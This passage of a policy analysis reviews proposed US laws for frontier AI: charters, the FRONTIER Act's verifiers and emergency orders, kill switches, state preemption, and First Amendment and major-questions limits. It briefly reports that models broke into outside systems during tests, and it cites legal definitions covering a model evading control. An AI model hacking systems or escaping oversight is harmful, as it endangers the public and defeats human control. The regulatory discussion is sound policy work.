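Only the National AI Charter Act would clearly require licensing. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, published the outline on October 1. A company would need a federal charter to operate, as a national bank does, and federal approval before releasing a high-risk system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would decide whether to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would charter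 smaller ones. Companies would have to renew their charters every 10 years and prove the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government testing facilities.

Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the plan because banks, drug makers and nuclear operators already have to meet public terms before doing business. But Congress does not vote on each new drug company. Members could refuse an AI company's charter for reasons unrelated to safety, so approval would be more political than under the 2023 Senate framework, which left licenses to an independent body. The outline also does not define "AI company", and many of its terms have little to do with dangerous models. For example, a chartered company could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, and its board would need a union representative.

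Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is stricter than licensing. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research and to get into secured systems without authorization. Models broke into outside systems during the summer's tests, so the ban might cover existing models, depending on how many of the criteria a model has to meet.

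### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on July 23. The bill does create licenses, but only for the outside organizations that check developers. Its text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses the same training threshold as Biden's order and counts the computation spent on later fine-tuning. The duties grow with the developer's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

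- **Every frontier developer** publishes a report on a new model's capabilities and risks no later than its release, and tells the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- **A large developer** (more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending) also publishes and follows a plan for managing catastrophic risks, registers with the department and pays for an annual audit.
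- **A very large developer** (more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending) also hires a licensed verification organization to assess whether its safeguards are adequate.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The harm must result from the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control. Safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh this risk. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether they do, since one might give more weight to the model's medical uses and the other to a small chance of an engineered epidemic.

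The department would have to revoke a verifier's license if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives verifiers an incentive to be strict that auditors under the September accord lack. But the bill weakens that incentive by protecting licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

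A bad assessment does not by itself stop a release. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix the problems, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the plan is good enough. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions no requirement to pass before release. But if the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. The power over internal use matters because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it.

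Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on a developer on March 1:

- **March 11:** The developer's last day to ask for an expedited hearing.
- **April 10:** The Secretary's last day to decide, if the developer asked on March 11.
- **April 15:** The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it.
- **July 14:** A final order issued on April 15 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it on the basis of new findings.

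Courts could not review the provisional order until a final order was issued, except to hear certain constitutional claims. A company could therefore lose a model for 45 days before it could bring an ordinary court challenge. Anthropic's restrictions ended after 18 days. In most other respects the company would be better off than Anthropic was. The order would have to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting it. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to share the evidence and bear the burden of proof. Congress would get a copy of the order within three days.

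An emergency order is much like the June 12 letter for the company that receives it, because it forbids a model until the order expires or an official lifts it. But other developers could keep releasing models without asking permission, so the bill would not set up a licensing system.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. This might not have stopped the letter to Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence would get the models, and a future Secretary could argue that this is a different ground. The developer would reply that foreign intelligence services were a concern mainly because the models could help them carry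 out serious cyberattacks. The clause covers actions based even "in substantial part" on catastrophic risk, which favors the developer. The bill would do less about a request like the one to OpenAI, because a court would have little to undo if the company had agreed to wait.

By November the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties. Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, her partner on the bill, according to a Politico report summarized by Lau and colleagues. The new version would require more incident reporting. It would also require disclosures and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement.

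### Other powers to stop a model

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on the same day, would mostly apply after something has gone wrong. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with more than $100 million worth of computation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), describes the power more broadly, as covering a system that "can cause catastrophic harm".

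Neither version of the bill would create a licensing system, because developers would not need permission to release a model. But if the bill covered open models, it could in effect ban the largest developers from releasing them, because a developer cannot shut down copies of an open model.

Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating a separate bill. In September, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) relayed an account from Senate aides and others close to the talks. They said the bill would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. The bill would resemble merger review if a developer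 could release its model unless officials objected in time. It would be licensing if the developer had to wait for officials to find the model safe.

AI companies also disagree about whether the government should be able to block a model's release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) contrasts plans that OpenAI and Anthropic published in June. OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) conduct mandatory evaluations of models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Under Anthropic's plan, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

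In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, released the outline of another bill. Other members prefer liability. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, for example, want to let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents.

### State laws and preemption

Three states already have binding laws on frontier developers, and none of them requires permission to release a model:

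- **California's SB 53**, which is in force, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents.
- **New York's RAISE Act** imposes similar duties and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a legal article on Mondaq.
- **Illinois's SB 315** adds independent safety audits.

The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, would have barred state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept a bill that overrode state laws, and that Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos motivated her to support one. The bar could have covered these three state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American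 AI Act* (2026). The draft would also have established CAISI in statute, so a president could no longer abolish it without Congress. The two sponsors later developed its provisions on frontier models into the FRONTIER Act.

The FRONTIER Act's own bar on state laws has no expiration date, but it covers less. States could not impose new duties on developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risks. Nor could they cite catastrophic risk to require outside certification or approval before a developer releases a model. The bill would therefore prevent states from licensing frontier models on safety grounds, but it would not create a federal license. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general laws. Under Trahan's reported rewrite, they could keep laws stricter than the federal one.

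Developers argue that one national standard is easier to follow than many state ones. The main danger, as Khan warns, is that Congress might block state laws before their replacement works. The FRONTIER Act has this problem because it would give large developers a year after enactment to publish their risk plans, but would not delay the bar on state laws. California might therefore have to stop enforcing its rules months before the federal ones applied.

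The federal rules could also be late. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to issue them through notice and comment. In their legal study of possible restrictions on AI, *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) write that White House review can take up to 90 days before the comment period and another 90 after it. With a 30-day comment period, the process could take up to 210 days, plus the time to write the rules. Congress could avoid some of the delay by exempting the rules from White House review. ARI would let a federal law override state laws only if it met the group's minimum conditions for safety, and only on the subjects it covered.

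### The First Amendment

A developer challenging a licensing law would probably argue that it is a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before publication. Courts treat prior restraints with more suspicion than punishment after publication. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

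The developer would first have to show that a model is speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a license before publishing an encryption program. He won in the lower courts, and a federal appeals court treated source code as a form of expression. The court did not extend this to object code, because object code instructs machines rather than people. The case never reached the Supreme Court, and its rulings do not bind other courts.

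Mark and Scher think a model's weights are more like object code, because nobody communicates ideas through trillions of numbers. They think the First Amendment probably does protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss. The counterargument is that a language model's function is to produce language, so its functional and expressive parts cannot be separated. Other appeals courts have recognized that the same code can be both functional and expressive. This argument is most persuasive for open models, because other people study and change the weights.

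A model's answers have a better claim to First Amendment protection. A person who uses a model to write a political essay is still speaking, and the amendment also protects listeners. The Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda, for example. Mark and Scher therefore expect courts to protect answers as the speech of human users, but not as the model's own. Peter Salib, a law professor whose work they cite, argues that AI outputs are not protected speech.

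Licensing could be constitutional even if models are speech. Courts have allowed officials to require permits for films and parades if the law has clear standards, officials decide quickly, the applicant can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders come fairly close to meeting these conditions. Their weak point is that ordinary court review is unavailable for 45 days. The exception for constitutional claims covers a challenge to the statute itself, but it may not cover a claim that a particular order violated a company's rights. Jayapal's plan would be more vulnerable, because Congress would have no deadline for voting on a charter and would not have to give reasons for refusing one.

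The outcome would also depend on what officials tested. If they tested whether a model can break into a bank's computers, a court might treat the requirement as a regulation of conduct and require only a substantial connection to an important government interest. A rule against explaining how to make a biological weapon restricts speech on a particular subject, so the government would have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The government can meet that standard, as it did in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), when the Supreme Court let it forbid a charity from teaching two designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States.

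Critics can reply that safety tests affect speech as well. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also shift its political leanings, and developers do not fully understand how training changes a model.

Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a well-designed approval system. This seems right for closed models, if officials publish the standards and test for abilities such as hacking. A ban on publishing weights would be harder to defend, and a license that depended on the political views in a model's outputs would probably fail. These are predictions, because when Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, the Supreme Court had not decided whether AI outputs are speech.

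### The major questions doctrine

If Congress does not pass a licensing law, the major questions doctrine makes it difficult for an administration to find that power in an existing statute. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that these words were not the "clear congressional authorization" the agency needed for a plan to move electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. In 2024, the Court also told lower courts to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous statutes.

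Mark and Scher have no doubt that approving AI models is a major question, noting that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 alone. They conclude that no existing agency has the power to approve models. They think even the Defense Production Act would probably not grant that power, because it is meant to secure supplies rather than restrict them.

The government's best reply is that some old statutes are clear enough. The Export Control Reform Act expressly lets the Commerce Department require export licenses, so the department can require one for sending weights abroad without a creative reading of the law. The argument is much weaker for the June 12 letter, which treated ordinary use of a chatbot as an export. Courts also give less weight to an agency's interpretation when it has changed, and the department had changed its view of remote use. The government would stress national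 security, where courts usually defer more to the president.

The doctrine keeps agencies from stretching old statutes, which leaves them fewer ways to act before Congress passes a new one. Congress often acts only after a disaster, as it did when it created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Mark and Scher argue that waiting for a similar disaster before regulating AI could be too late.

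Congress can solve the problem by granting the power in plain words, as the FRONTIER Act does for emergency orders. The bill also provides that no other law authorizes such restrictions unless it expressly refers to the emergency section. If the bill passed, an agency could no longer rely on an older, vaguer statute to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

### After the November 2026 elections

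Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the next Congress, according to Lau and colleagues. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate. To override a veto, Democrats would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. A law on frontier models therefore almost certainly needs Trump's signature.

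CityNews reported on December 4 that Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. But he signed the September accord, which left open the possibility of turning its steps into law. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework. That framework advised against a new federal rulemaking body, which is an argument against Jayapal's charter authority. A bill that put the Commerce Department in charge of audits and incident reports would be an easier compromise.

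Both parties have a reason to act, since 64% of Americans said in a September poll that AI was developing too fast. Some Republicans have already cosponsored bills to regulate it. The hardest issue may be whether a national law should override state laws, as the White House wants. Democrats will have 30 governorships, so many of them will want to protect what their states have passed. Democrats also disagree about whether to create a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders oppose it because it would take work away from them.

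The annual defense bill could become law sooner. In November, members of both parties were trying to add chip export limits to the fiscal year 2027 version, and House leaders of both parties supported the idea. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China and would also ban remote access to them. These provisions concern chips, so they would not create a license for AI models. However, an express ban on remote access would add to the evidence that existing export law does not cover it.
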